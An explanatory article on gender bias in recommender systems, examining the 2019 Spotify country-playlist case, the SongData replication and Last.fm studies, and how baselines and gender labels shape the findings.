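# Gender bias in music, film and game recommendation, and whether personalisation narrows cultural exposure

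## How recommenders work and what gender bias in them means

A recommender system is software that picks and ranks items for a user, using records of what people have chosen and sometimes descriptions of the items. Spotify uses such systems to fill playlists, Netflix to arrange its home page, and the game store Steam to decide which titles a visitor sees first. These systems influence much of what people play and watch. Netflix reported in 2015 that nearly 80% of the hours streamed on its service came from its recommender's suggestions (cited in Howorka, 2024, *Investigating Fairness in Recommender Systems*).

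Researchers studying gender bias ask whether recommenders show less work by women than by men, give women worse recommendations than men, or treat some songs, films and games as being for one gender. Researchers also ask whether personalised recommendations narrow the range of work people come across.

### From a table of plays to a ranked list

The classic technique, collaborative filtering, recommends what people with histories similar to the user's have chosen. It doesn't require information about the songs themselves. Suppose a service has four listeners and five songs, and a 1 marks a song that the listener has played.

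| Listener | Song 1 | Song 2 | Song 3 | Song 4 | Song 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | | | |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Chloe | 1 | | | 1 | |
| Dev | | | | 1 | 1 |

A very simple method for choosing a song for Ana starts by counting how many songs she shares with each of the others: two with Ben, one with Chloe and none with Dev. It then scores each song Ana has not played by adding up the counts of the people who have played it. Song 3 scores 2, from Ben. Song 4 scores 1, with 1 from Chloe and 0 from Dev, and Song 5 scores 0. Song 3 therefore ranks first. A popularity chart would have put Song 4 above it, because two people have played Song 4 and only one has played Song 3.

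If gender affects who listens to what, that pattern is in the table and affects the scores, even though this calculation doesn't use Ana's gender or the singers'.

A real table has millions of rows and is almost entirely blank, so two people with much the same taste may not share a single song. Matrix factorisation gets round this. In the version that Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, made standard, every user and every item has a vector, which is just a list of numbers, and the predicted score is the product of the two:

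score(user, item) = (user's 1st number × item's 1st number) + (user's 2nd number × item's 2nd number) + …

Training adjusts all these numbers until the products come close to the known entries in the table, with a penalty on large values so that the model does not memorise the data. If Ana's vector is (0.9, 0.2), Song 3's is (0.8, 0.1) and Song 4's is (0.1, 0.9), then Song 3 scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 for Ana and Song 4 scores 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27. The model predicts a match when a listener's vector and a song's vector are close, even if the table has no entry for that pair.

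Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for. Koren and colleagues illustrated the idea with a hypothetical map of films. They named its two axes themselves, and one ran from female-oriented to male-oriented. But a trained model can contain a similar direction even if its data includes no gender labels.

Once every item has a score, the system sorts them and shows the top few. This last step turns small differences in score into large differences in exposure, meaning how often and how high in the list a musician's work appears. If the screen has room for ten songs, the song with the eleventh-best score isn't shown, however narrowly it missed. Exposure is what matters to a musician. Commercial services also layer several models and mix in human choices. *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming* (Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer, 2020), co-written by two people who worked at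 Spotify, reports that editors pick tracks with algorithmic tools, while algorithms often rank tracks from pools that editors chose. Outsiders who find a skew in the final list can rarely tell which layer it came from.

A new user's row in the table is empty, so the system must make recommendations before it has data on their taste. This is called the cold-start problem. The system can fall back on whatever is popular or on other information about the person, and designers have been tempted to use gender from the beginning. *Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023) describes Grundy, a book recommender from the late 1970s that built gender stereotypes into its first suggestions and let the user correct them in conversation.

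### Popularity and the feedback loop

This arithmetic favours popular songs. Song 1 appears in three of the four rows above, so it would be recommended to almost any newcomer whose history overlapped with anyone's. Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to show already popular items more than users' own histories warrant. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) found no agreed definition of the term, and some researchers apply it to lopsided training data rather than to the resulting recommendations.

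Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, a study largely from Amazon Music, sort the existing measures by what they compare. Some record how popular the recommended items are in absolute terms. Others record how unevenly the recommendations fall across the catalogue. The measures closest to the definition above compare a user's recommendations with that same user's history, and the best known of them is popularity lift:

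popularity lift = (average popularity of recommended items − average popularity of items in the user's history) ÷ average popularity of items in the user's history

A listener whose past songs average 1,000 plays and whose recommended songs average 1,500 has a lift of 0.5. Schirmer and colleagues object that the formula compares only averages. Someone who loves both chart hits and obscure demos could receive a list of moderately popular songs that suits neither taste and still have a lift of zero.

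Whether popularity bias reduces women's exposure depends on the catalogue and on how far up the popularity ranking the recommender favours artists. Schirmer and colleagues think it does, reasoning that women are under-represented among artists and that favouring popular artists reinforces this. *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues, 2020) uses older listening histories from the music site Last.fm, where women made up about 16% of the most-played fifth of artists and 18% of the rest. Favouring the most-played artists there would slightly lower women's share. But the *Make Music Equal Report* (2025) from Chartmetric, a company that sells music data, puts women at 17% of undiscovered solo artists and around 28% of superstars, so a recommender that favoured superstars in that catalogue would raise women's share.

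A tilt in either direction can reinforce itself. Suppose two equally good songs have 60 and 40 plays. The system recommends the leader, which then gets 80 of the next 100 plays. The totals are now 140 and 60, so the leader's share has risen from 60% to 70%, and the system is next trained on those plays as evidence of taste. In this feedback loop, people choose from what the system recommends, and the system learns from their choices. The strength of the loop depends on how much listening starts from recommendations and on whether the service deliberately recommends some songs with few plays.

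### Three meanings of gender bias

"Gender bias" refers to at least three things in this field, and evidence of one is often not evidence of the others.

Creator-side bias is a difference in exposure between works by women and works by men, measured against a stated baseline. For example, a folk playlist would show this bias if women made 35% of the available folk songs but got only 20% of the places. User-side bias is a difference in the quality or kind of recommendations that women and men receive. A film service might put something worth watching in the top ten for most men but for far fewer women. A gender association is a link inside a model between a kind of content and users of one gender. A game store's model might link shooters with male players, and so show a new account marked female puzzle games instead.

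A service could recommend songs by women in exact proportion to their share of the catalogue, but recommend them only to female listeners. It would then have no creator-side bias but a very strong gender association.

In *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) use "bias" for a systematic departure from an intended target, which is a fact about the system, and "fairness" for the moral or legal judgement about it. Some biases are harmless, and engineers introduce others on purpose to make up for earlier ones.

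Research has focused more on users than on creators. Pinney and colleagues examined 598 papers on search and recommendation from 2017 to 2021 that mentioned gender or sex, and found that only 73 used a gender variable. The variable mainly described users in 52 of those papers and creators in 5. Howorka's later review of 24 papers on fairness in recommenders also found that researchers mostly meant fairness to users. There is much less evidence on how women musicians, directors or game developers fare.

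### The choice of baseline

If five of the twenty songs in a list are by women, whether that 25% share counts as bias depends on the baseline it is compared with. Shakespeare and colleagues use a measure called bias disparity, which is the change in women's share from a group of users' past choices to their recommendations, divided by the past share. The same calculation works with any baseline. Here, the catalogue share comes from Chartmetric's count of solo artists, and the listener is hypothetical.

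| Baseline | Women's share in the baseline | How far 25% departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Half the population | 50% | −50% |
| Solo artists in the catalogue | 18% | +39% |
| This listener's own past plays | 30% | −17% |

One list, then, under-represents women by half, over-represents them by more than a third, or trims a listener's existing taste a little.

None of these baselines is simply the right one, because each assigns blame differently. The population baseline holds a recommender responsible for everything that happened before a song reached it, including who got music lessons and who got a record deal. The catalogue baseline takes that history as given. It also counts every hobbyist with an upload the same as a touring professional, and nearly two thirds of Chartmetric's artists are at the undiscovered stage. The listener's own past seems the most modest standard and is the most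 comfortable one for a company, but past plays came partly from earlier recommendations. A system that spent years pushing men's songs could reproduce the resulting history exactly and score a bias disparity of zero.

The current figures for music come from two reports. The USC Annenberg Inclusion Initiative's *Popular Music Still Shuts Out Women as Artists, Songwriters & Producers* (March 2026) covers the year-end Billboard Hot 100, and *Female artists nearly double their presence in the global charts* (2025), from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, covers Apple Music. The film figures come from *The Celluloid Ceiling*, by the Center for the Study of Women in Television and Film, and from a separate count by the Annenberg group, reported in TheWrap's *Female Directors See 'Complete Reversal' of Progress*. The figure for game players comes from a YouGov survey of 13,545 Americans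 in *Essential Facts About the U.S. Video Game Industry* (2026), a report by a trade body, the Entertainment Software Association. It counts anyone who plays for at least an hour a week on any device.

| Group | Women's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Solo artists with known pronouns, worldwide, 2025 | 18% | Chartmetric |
| Top 100 artists by Chartmetric's own score, 2025 | 33% | Chartmetric |
| Artists on the year-end Hot 100, 2025 | 36.1% | USC Annenberg Inclusion Initiative |
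| Most-streamed songs on Apple Music, 2024 | about 30% | WIPO |
| Directors of the top 250 US films, 2025 | 13% | Center for the Study of Women in Television and Film |
| Directors of the top 100 US films, 2025 | 10% | Center for the Study of Women in Television and Film |
| Directors of the top 100 US films, 2025 (Annenberg count) | 8.1% | TheWrap |
| US video game players, 2026 | 46% | Entertainment Software Association |

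Women's share of artists on the Hot 100 has risen from 22.7% in 2012, though the Annenberg group sees no real change since 2023. Their share is far lower among songwriters and producers, at 14.5% and 4.4% respectively on the 2025 chart. A study of songwriters will therefore have a very different baseline from a study of performers. In film, the Annenberg count included only nine women among 111 directors, so one more woman would have raised their share by almost a percentage point.

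The gender split among game players differs greatly between genres. In the survey, half of the men and 23% of the women had played shooters regularly in the past year, while 49% of the men and 71% of the women had played puzzle games regularly. Combined with the overall gender split, these figures put women at roughly 29% of shooter players. A store that showed shooters to women and men equally often would be even-handed by one standard but would ignore a real average difference by another.

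### Where gender labels come from

All these shares need someone to say who is a woman, and the labels are weaker than the decimal points suggest.

Much academic work on music relies on MusicBrainz, an open encyclopedia that volunteers edit. Under its guideline *Artist*, editors should enter the gender an artist identifies as. They can enter only one value, and "non-binary" is the broadest option for anyone whom "male" or "female" does not fit. MusicBrainz gives bands no value because "Groups do not have genders." According to its *Database statistics* (2026), 42.4% of the 2.2 million artists that are not groups are male, 12.8% are female, and 44.5% have no gender set. More volunteer effort has not closed this gap, since the share with no gender set was 44.3% in 2024, when there were about 400,000 fewer artists (MusicBrainz, 2024).

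The missing gender labels change the baseline. Women make up 12.8% of all the individual artists but 23.1% of those labelled male or female. A recommendation list with 20% women is above the first figure and below the second, so a researcher could report bias in either direction from the same database. The true share could also be higher than both figures. If every unlabelled artist were a woman, it would be 57%, which is very unlikely but which the data alone do not rule out.

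The gaps in the labels probably do not cancel out, even though the same labels are used for both the list and the catalogue. Well-known artists attract editors, and recommendation lists lean towards well-known artists, so the labels are likely to be more complete for the list than for the catalogue. Shakespeare and colleagues could identify a gender for only 27% of the artists in their larger Last.fm dataset, and they dropped listeners with more than a quarter of their artists unlabelled. Epps-Darling and colleagues used metadata that companies compile and license, and had labels for about 86% of streams. Much of that difference must come from counting streams instead of artists, because one labelled star accounts for millions of streams.

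Researchers have to decide how to classify bands by gender. Shakespeare and colleagues go by the majority of members, so they would count a band with a female singer and three male players as male, and exclude a band of two women and two men as a tie. *Large scale analysis of gender bias and sexism in song lyrics* (2022) would label both bands "mixed", and would discard either if any member's gender was missing. Epps-Darling and colleagues also have a mixed category. Counting only solo artists is simpler but can skew the results. Shakespeare and colleagues noticed that the most-played male acts on Last.fm were more often bands than the most-played female acts, so a solo-only count there would remove more plays of male acts and make women's share look larger.

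Non-binary artists are mostly missing from the results. MusicBrainz lists 2,292 of them, about one in a thousand artists. Shakespeare and colleagues dropped the "other" category because it was too sparse to analyse, and the metadata used in the Spotify study combined non-binary artists with artists of unknown gender, so the two groups could not be separated. *STraDa* (2024), a dataset of singers, has fewer non-binary artists than studies of the wider population would suggest, and its creators could not guarantee that the labels were accurate.

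Chartmetric instead collects the pronouns in artists' biographies on streaming services. By this method, 3% of solo artists use "they" or another pronoun besides "he" and "she". The company acknowledges that pronouns are only a proxy for gender. Chartmetric's *Championing Gender Equity in the Music Industry* also notes that "they" often refers to a group, so a band mistaken for a solo artist would inflate the 3%.

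Data on listeners' gender usually comes from what they enter when they open an account. Listeners therefore describe themselves, but only within the options on the form, and those who answer may not be typical. About 72% of the Last.fm listeners in the larger dataset were men. In a 2018 sample of 200,000 American Spotify subscribers, 46% were women and 0.06%, or about 120 people, identified as non-binary.

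### Filter bubbles and two kinds of diversity

The worry that personalisation narrows what people see is usually called the "filter bubble", after the 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* by Eli Pariser, an American writer and internet activist. Pariser argued that personalised search engines and news feeds show people more and more of what they have already clicked on. In this account, each user is alone in the bubble, cannot see what the filter has left out, and never chose to enter. In one of Pariser's examples, two friends searched for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill, and one got news of the spill while the other got information for investors.

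An anecdote like that shows that results differ between people, but not that either person's view of the world shrank. Pariser was also writing mainly about news and politics, where missing the other side's arguments does harm that missing a jazz record does not. His claim needs to be tested separately for entertainment. By 2020, Epps-Darling and colleagues could already cite studies on both sides, and experiments at streaming services have since tested it directly.

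Researchers testing whether personalisation narrows exposure have to specify which kind of diversity they mean. Individual diversity is how varied one person's consumption is, while aggregate diversity is how varied the consumption of all users is, taken together. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose Ana and Ben both hear the same four artists on a hit station, then switch to a personalised service that gives Ana three jazz musicians and Ben three metal bands. Individual diversity falls from four artists to three, while aggregate diversity rises from four to six. Whether this change is welcome depends on whether the concern is closed-mindedness among listeners or exposure for little-known musicians.

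Counting artists is the crudest way to measure this. Some researchers, including Schirmer and colleagues, define "aggregate diversity" more narrowly, as the share of the catalogue that the system recommends to at least one person. On that measure, a song recommended to one person counts as much as a song recommended to a million. Entropy and the Gini index avoid this problem because they account for how evenly the recommendations are spread.

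None of these measures includes gender. If two of the four artists on the hit station are women, but only one of the six on the personalised service is, aggregate diversity rises by half while women's share of the artists falls from 50% to 17%.

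## Country music playlists on Spotify, 2019

In September 2019 the country singer Martina McBride started a Spotify playlist named "Country Music". Spotify suggested ten songs to add, all by men. She refreshed the suggestions 13 times, going past 135 songs by men, before Spotify suggested one by a woman, Carrie Underwood's "Church Bells". She posted photographs of the lists on Instagram.

Kruh (2019), in *Martina McBride Stirs Battle with Spotify Over Gender Imbalance*, a *People* interview with the singer, puts that song at number 136, which is consistent with the 140 songs in the opening list and 13 refreshes. NewsChannel5's *Martina McBride calls out Spotify over lack of female representation* gives 14 refreshes and more than 140 songs, perhaps because the station counted the first list as a refresh. McBride had been listening to Sara Evans, another female country singer, just before she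 made the playlist, so her recent listening seems to have had little effect on the suggestions.

Brittany Schaffer, Spotify's head of artist and label marketing in Nashville, contacted McBride within a day, and the two met for coffee. McBride told Kruh that Schaffer tried to explain the disparity and said "our engineers are trying to fix it". Marian Dicus, Spotify's global head of artist and label marketing, then issued a public statement calling the experience "unacceptable". Dicus said Spotify was working on it and pointed to the company's campaigns for women in music, but did not explain the cause.

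### From a title to a list of songs

Spotify called the feature Recommended Songs. It suggests ten tracks at a time based on a playlist's title, its songs, or both, according to *An Analysis of Approaches Taken in the ACM RecSys Challenge 2018* (Zamani, Schedl and colleagues, 2018), a paper with two Spotify co-authors. A new playlist has no songs, so the feature can use only the title. This is the cold-start problem again, with a playlist in place of a user. When a user complained about getting suggestions from titles alone in melsbells46's Spotify forum thread, *Recommended Songs Algorithm Not Working*, a Spotify moderator replied that this was the expected behaviour for new, empty playlists.

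Spotify's public statements don't explain how the feature turned a title into songs. The best clue is a contest that Zamani and colleagues describe. Spotify released a million playlists made by its users and challenged outside teams to guess the songs missing from 10,000 others, including 1,000 for which the teams saw only a title. One team drew songs from existing playlists with similar titles. It also ran matrix factorisation, treating each title as a listener, with the songs people had filed under a title such as "country music" as its listening history. If title matching produced too few songs, the team added the most popular tracks in the data.

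If Spotify's own system worked at all like this, the songs McBride saw were ranked by how often other people had put them in playlists with names like hers. Such a ranking can place women's songs far down the list even if the system has no gender labels. Suppose 1,000 users have playlists called "country music", and the system ranks songs by how many of those playlists contain them. If 121 songs by men are each in 50 or more of the playlists, and the most popular song by a woman is in 49, her song ranks 122nd.

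These methods also perform worst when a playlist is empty. The contest measured how many refreshes a user would need before seeing a song that belonged in the playlist, with a complete miss counted as 51. The ten best teams averaged 10 to 13 refreshes when they had only a playlist's title. With one song in the playlist, the average fell to between 3.5 and 5, and with five songs it fell to about one. McBride had started with an empty playlist, and adding a few songs by women would probably have changed the suggestions quickly.

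### The SongData repeat

McBride's list might have been a fluke that spread because it was startling, so the musicologist Jada Watson checked, through SongData, her project tracking who gets played on country radio. *Reflecting on Spotify's Recommender System* (Watson, 2019) describes how, on 24 September 2019, SongData made a new playlist called "country music" and refreshed the suggestions until they started again from the beginning. That took 42 refreshes and 430 songs. The first song by a woman, Miranda Lambert's "Mama's Broken Heart", was number 122. Any changes Spotify's engineers had made in the two weeks since McBride's posts had little effect on these suggestions.

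Watson published totals for the first 200 songs and for all 430, and these are enough to divide the list into three stretches.

| Position in the list | Songs by men | Songs by women | Songs by mixed groups | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–121 | 121 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 122–200 | 68 | 6 | 5 | 7.6% |
| 201–430 | 183 | 34 | 13 | 14.8% |
| Whole list | 372 | 40 | 18 | 9.3% |

Women's share rises further down the list, where songs get less exposure. Someone who refreshed ten times would have seen 110 songs, none by a woman.

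Could this order be luck? If each place in the list had a 40 in 430 chance of going to a woman, the chance of 121 places in a row without one would be

(390 ÷ 430)¹²¹ ≈ 0.0000074, or about 1 in 135,000.

This calculation treats every place as a separate draw. In a true shuffle of these 430 songs, each man's song near the top leaves fewer men's songs for the places that follow, so the odds lengthen to about 1 in 1.2 million. But songs by the same artist may tend to appear together, which makes long runs more likely. In the extreme case, where each artist's songs came in a single block and only the blocks were shuffled, the first 121 songs would include about 50 of the 176 artists. The chance that none of them was one of the 20 women would still be only around 1 in 1,000. Watson also chose the test before seeing the result, so nobody picked this list out of many because it was unusual.

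So the order needs explaining as well as the share. But a recommender is supposed to rank songs, so ruling out chance shows only that whatever Spotify sorted by was correlated with the singer's gender. Spotify could have sorted by the number of plays, the number of playlists containing a song, or something else.

Watson argues that if the algorithm treated everyone equally, women would hold a steady share all the way down the list, as men roughly do. That would be true if listeners filed women's songs under "country music" as often as men's. If they did so less often, a system that faithfully followed those habits would rank women's songs lower. Watson's findings are compatible with either case, and what Spotify would have had to fix depends on which is true.

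### The comparison with country radio

Hollabaugh (2020), in *SongData Study Reveals Women’s Voices Are “Nearly Invisible” On Country Radio*, reports that women got 10% of country radio airplay in 2019, almost the same as their 9.3% share of Watson's full list. In terms of bias disparity, with radio as the baseline, women's share is 7% below in the full list, 70% below in the first 200 songs, and 100% below in the first 121. Kruh cites a count by the Annenberg group in which women were 16% of country's recording artists from 2014 to 2018, and Watson's 9.3% is 42% below that.

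The playlists' overall share of women could therefore be copied from radio, but their order could not, because radio programmers tend to spread women out. In 2015 a radio consultant compared women to the tomatoes in a salad, to be sprinkled through a playlist and never played back-to-back. *They Don't Play a Lady-O on Country Radio* (Diehm and Watson, 2023), an essay in the online magazine The Pudding, traces the practice back to at least the 1960s and cites a widely read programming manual that advises against playing more than two female singers in a row. One former programme director defended the practice as balance, saying there were so few hits by women that stations had to space them out, but airplay itself helps to make hits.

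Diehm and Watson tested whether stations still followed the rule, using logs from 29 country stations in the largest American markets across 2022. Women received 11% of country airplay that year, according to SongData's *Are Songs by Women Played Back-to-Back on Country Radio?* (2023), and 0.50% of plays were songs by women that followed another song by a woman. If songs were played in random order, that rate would be about 1.2% (0.11 × 0.11). Twenty of the 29 stations gave women less than 11% of plays, which lowers the expected rate somewhat, but it would be as low as 0.5% only where women had about 7% of plays. At one station, which Diehm and Watson followed for 19 days, 64 of 6,474 plays were back-to-back songs by women and 4,231 were back-to-back songs by men.

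If Spotify had also copied radio's order, McBride would have seen a woman about once in every ten songs. Something in the ranking made women rarer than on radio at the top of the list, where position matters most. Radio stations, though, schedule women disproportionately in the evening and overnight, when fewer people listen, and 46.1% of the instances SongData found of women played back-to-back were in the overnight hours. On both Spotify and radio, women's share of places or plays overstates their share of the audience.

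SongData's *Redlining in Country Music 2.0* notes that radio programmers often count a mixed group as "female", but Watson counted such groups separately. Including them with the women would raise women's share of Watson's Spotify list from 9.3% to 13.5%. The first woman would still appear no earlier, because the first 121 songs were all by men.

Radio is only a stand-in for the data Spotify's system learned from. People who hear mostly men on the radio may well put mostly men in their playlists, and Spotify's own editors may have encouraged this. Watson cites a 2018 study by the journalist Liz Pelly in which Hot Country had the lowest share of women among Spotify's flagship playlists. But a playlist called "country music" can also draw on older songs, and women's share of the songs on Billboard's country chart was 33.1% in 1999, when McBride was regularly played on the radio, compared with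 11.4% in 2015. A system that learned from listeners' whole libraries therefore had many well-known songs by women to recommend.

Comparing the system's recommendations with playlists that users had called "country music" would show how much the recommender copied its users. If hardly any of the songs found most often in those playlists were by women, Spotify's system reproduced its users' habits, including the gap at the top. If women's songs ranked high in them, the system ranked those songs lower than users did. Researchers could check this using the million playlists released for the contest, at least for playlists created up to November 2017.

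Radio airplay has since become a poorer stand-in for what country listeners stream. SongData's *Two Years Later*, Watson's 2026 update, puts women's share of country airplay at 9.87% in 2023, 8.39% in 2024 and 8.08% in 2025. That is about one song an hour by women, against 11 by men. Three singers, Lainey Wilson, Megan Moroney and Ella Langley, accounted for 44.6% of women's airplay. Yet in March 2026 Moroney and Langley topped Billboard's main song and album charts at the same time, and Watson credits streaming, touring and a growing fan base for such successes. A recommender trained on recent streams might now have less male-dominated data than a radio programmer has.

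### The limits of testing from outside

Watson called the exercise "a study of what the algorithm produced", which is roughly what the evidence supports. McBride's account and SongData's received similar recommendations two weeks apart, though different women broke the run of male artists. The problem was therefore real and not confined to one user, and Spotify did not dispute it.

SongData tested only one playlist title, from one account, on one day. Watson could not tell whether "country" or "country road trip" would have led to the same songs, or whether the account's location or history affected the results. The test included no other genre for comparison, so it cannot show whether the problem is specific to country. An empty playlist also cannot show how much music by women Spotify's listeners hear overall, because measuring that requires the company's own stream data.

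Researchers could run a stronger outside test at little expense. They could open a few dozen new accounts, give each an empty playlist with one of several titles, and record the suggestions on several days. They could then add one song by a woman to half of the playlists and one by a man to the rest, and measure how much the two groups' suggestions diverged. This would show how much the result depended on the title, the account and the day, though not how Spotify chooses the songs.

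Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the playlist-title test by late 2026. In the closest study, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Vermont titled *Gender Bias in Spotify Recommendations*, White (2024) set up test accounts with different genders and favourite genres and examined what the personalised playlist Discover Weekly gave them. White found signs of bias by the gender of both the artist and the user, and the effects differed between genres. Because Discover Weekly is based on a listener's history, these results don't show whether Spotify fixed its suggestions for empty playlists.

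Front Porch Music's *Women In Country Spotlight* (2024) found women on 18 of the 75 songs, or 24%, in North Country, a playlist from Spotify Canada. That figure includes every duet and guest appearance. It is less comparable to McBride's experience because it covers one of Spotify's own playlists rather than songs suggested for a user's playlist.

The service has also changed. Spotify (2026) lists the inputs it considers most significant to its recommendations, including a user's listening, location, language and age, the behaviour of other users, and the genre of the music. The list doesn't include gender or playlist titles, though Spotify doesn't claim it is complete. Users can now also describe the playlist they want to an AI tool, and a search for "low key country and rock" may lead Spotify to create one immediately. Anyone repeating McBride's experiment today would need to test those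 typed requests too.

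## Women artists in recommendations built from Last.fm data

McBride and Watson could see only the output of Spotify's system. Researchers who train their own recommender also know its training data, so they can check whether it reproduces its listeners' habits or adds a skew of its own. In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) did this with listening histories from Last.fm. They measured where women artists appeared in the recommendations, then simulated a way of moving them higher in the list.

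### What musicians asked for

The project began with interviews, which *What is fair?* (Ferraro, Serra and Bauer, 2021) describes in full. Between December 2019 and March 2020, the researchers spoke to nine musicians, seven men and two women. Four had started their careers in Uruguay, four in Spain and one in Cuba. The researchers report that all nine agreed that streaming services should promote music by women until listening is balanced, though they did not want services to steer people towards particular genres. One man wanted the change to be gradual, so that users would not notice it, dislike it and leave. One of the women thought quotas would help but would not be enough without changes in education.

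The interview questions may have partly prompted this agreement. Ferraro and colleagues write that the musicians brought up women's under-representation in reply to an open question that did not mention gender, but the question about influencing users, as they list it, gives gender as an example. Only 23 of the 752 interview passages they coded were about gender balance, and one musician made no such comments.

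A second set of interviews produced no consensus. Dinnissen and Bauer (2023), in *Amplifying Artists' Voices*, held 14 interviews with musicians in the Netherlands in early 2022 and asked directly about promoting under-represented groups. In seven interviews the musicians wanted services to promote women and non-binary artists, in five they did not want gender to affect recommendations at all, and in two they were undecided. Four of the five interviews against were with men. The fifth was with a woman who plays metal. She pointed out that people often can't tell a singer's gender by ear in her genre, so software that guessed it from the sound would get it wrong. Another woman, one of the undecided, objected to treating women as "helpless children". Neither sample is large enough to show what musicians in general want, but the Dutch musicians' disagreement makes it hard to claim that re-ranking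 by gender is simply what artists have asked for.

### The same share, but later in the list

*Break the Loop* uses two public datasets. LFM-1b holds more than a billion plays by 120,000 people, and the older LFM-360k lists the artists that 359,000 people listened to. Ferraro and colleagues kept only solo artists whom MusicBrainz lists as male or female, and dropped artists and listeners with 30 or fewer interactions. This left 33,325 of the 3 million artists in LFM-1b, so the least-known musicians are missing from the results.

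The researchers used data without gender labels to train a kind of matrix factorisation called alternating least squares (ALS). ALS calculates the best vector for each listener while holding the artists' vectors fixed, then recalculates the artists' vectors while holding the listeners' vectors fixed, and repeats both steps until the vectors barely change.

In LFM-1b, women made up 25.26% of past listening and 25.44% of the artists in the ten-artist recommendation lists, so there was almost no creator-side bias in women's share relative to past listening. But the first woman appeared much further down the lists than the first man. Counting the top of the list as position 0, their average positions were 6.77 and 0.61, so someone reading down the list would pass almost seven men, on average, before reaching a woman.

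Some of that wait is simply due to there being fewer women. If each place has a probability p of going to a woman, the chance that exactly k men come before the first woman is (1 − p)ᵏ × p, and the average number of men before her is

(1 − p) ÷ p

For p = 25.44%, this is 2.93. Similarly, the average number of women before the first man is p ÷ (1 − p), or 0.34. Ferraro and colleagues do not make this comparison, but they report positions for lists of randomly chosen artists, and the formula gives almost exactly the same values. In the table below, the "by chance" columns come from the formula and the other figures come from the study.

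| Recommendations | Women's share | First woman | First woman, by chance | First man | First man, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM-1b artists, random | 23.30% | 3.30 | 3.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| LFM-1b artists, ALS | 25.44% | 6.77 | 2.93 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| LFM-360k artists, random | 22.77% | 3.40 | 3.39 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| LFM-360k artists, ALS | 26.27% | 8.32 | 2.81 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| LFM-1b songs, ALS | 28.99% | 24.92 | 2.45 | 4.70 | 0.41 |

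In all three ALS rows, both the first woman and the first man appear later than expected by chance. If the algorithm ranked men above women in everyone's list, the first man would appear earlier than expected by chance. Some lists must therefore open with several women, and many others with long runs of men. At least part of the gap comes from lists that are mostly one gender.

The whole gap between the first woman's average position and the first man's could arise because some listeners' lists contain a much larger share of women than others. Suppose 28% of listeners get lists that are 66% women, the other 72% get lists that are 10% women, and the artists in each list are in random order. Women's overall share is then 25.7%, the first woman's average position is 6.6 and the first man's is 0.62. These are close to the three reported figures, and slightly less rounded percentages match them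 exactly, even though no listener's list in this example ranks women lower than men.

Real listeners differ about this much. Shakespeare and colleagues, who studied the same datasets but included bands, found that for about 80% of users, women made up less than a fifth of their listening. The uneven recommendations may therefore reflect users' tastes. That would still matter to women musicians, because in the example nearly three quarters of their places in the recommendations go to 28% of listeners, and most people rarely come across them.

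The averages don't show how accurate the example is. Checking it would require women's share of each position in the lists, which the study doesn't include, but its results for songs offer a hint. In 17.0% of lists, the top song was by a woman and was one the listener had played but the researchers had hidden from the algorithm as a test, compared with 31.8% for songs by men. Women had 35% of these correct first places, more than their 29% share of the lists. Ferraro and colleagues interpret the gap between 17.0% and 31.8% as worse performance for women, but there were also fewer women to recommend. For the top ten places, women score higher than men in their table (0.219 to 0.114) but lower according to their text, so one of the two is probably a mistake.

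Accounts written for the public made the finding sound simpler. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers wrote that, on average, the first recommended track and the next six were by men, and that users had to wait until "song seven or eight" to hear a woman. That figure is correct for lists of artists, but in lists of songs the first woman came at about the 26th place. The average can also differ from a typical listener's experience. In the example above, just over half of listeners would find a woman among their first four artists, but some of the others would wait long enough to raise the average.

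The Independent's headline *Music recommendation algorithms increase gender gap by promoting fewer female artists* does not fit the results, because the algorithm recommended women about as often as people already listened to them. Utrecht University's *Music recommenders show a strong gender bias* reports the shares more accurately, with women making up roughly a quarter of the artists, the listening and the recommendations. It also says women are "lower down in the ranking", but the average positions do not establish this.

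### Popular artists and the missing bands

Shakespeare and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion from the same two datasets. All four methods they tested recommended male artists more than listeners had played them. The method that recommended the most popular artists to everyone favoured men the most. Matrix factorisation and a method based on similar listeners favoured men much less.

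When Ferraro and colleagues recommended the most popular artists to every user in the Last.fm dataset LFM-1b, women made up 32% of the lists, more than with the personalised algorithm ALS. When they recommended the most popular songs instead, two thirds were by women.

Most of this contradiction probably comes from bands, which Shakespeare and colleagues counted and Ferraro and colleagues left out. In LFM-1b, the five most-played male acts were all groups (Radiohead, the Beatles, Pink Floyd, Daft Punk and Metallica), while the five most-played female acts were all solo artists (Lana Del Rey, Lady Gaga, Rihanna, Björk and Madonna). Leaving bands out removed all five of these male acts and none of the female ones. Whether popularity bias hurts women on Last.fm thus depends on whether researchers include bands in the data.

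The two teams also set their algorithms different tasks. Ferraro and colleagues let ALS choose from the whole filtered catalogue. Shakespeare and colleagues had their algorithms pick five artists from ten that the listener had already played but were missing from the training data. The Shakespeare results therefore show which of a listener's existing artists the algorithms favour, and are weaker evidence about which new artists that listener would discover.

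Shakespeare and colleagues then repeated the test using only people who devoted more than 60% of their listening to women. So few qualified that the samples shrank to 100 people in LFM-1b and 400 in LFM-360k. This time the recommendations leaned further towards women. The method based on similar listeners exaggerated the majority preference, while matrix factorisation stayed closer to what people had played. The samples are small, but the reversal suggests that these algorithms amplify whichever gender dominates their data and have no separate bias towards men.

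### The comparison with book authors

Books are a useful comparison because the data are much closer to gender balance. Ekstrand and Kluver (2018), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, linked book records to library data on authors' gender. Women wrote 22.7% of the Library of Congress books with a known author gender, but their books received 48.2% of the ratings and shelf additions on Goodreads, a social network for readers.

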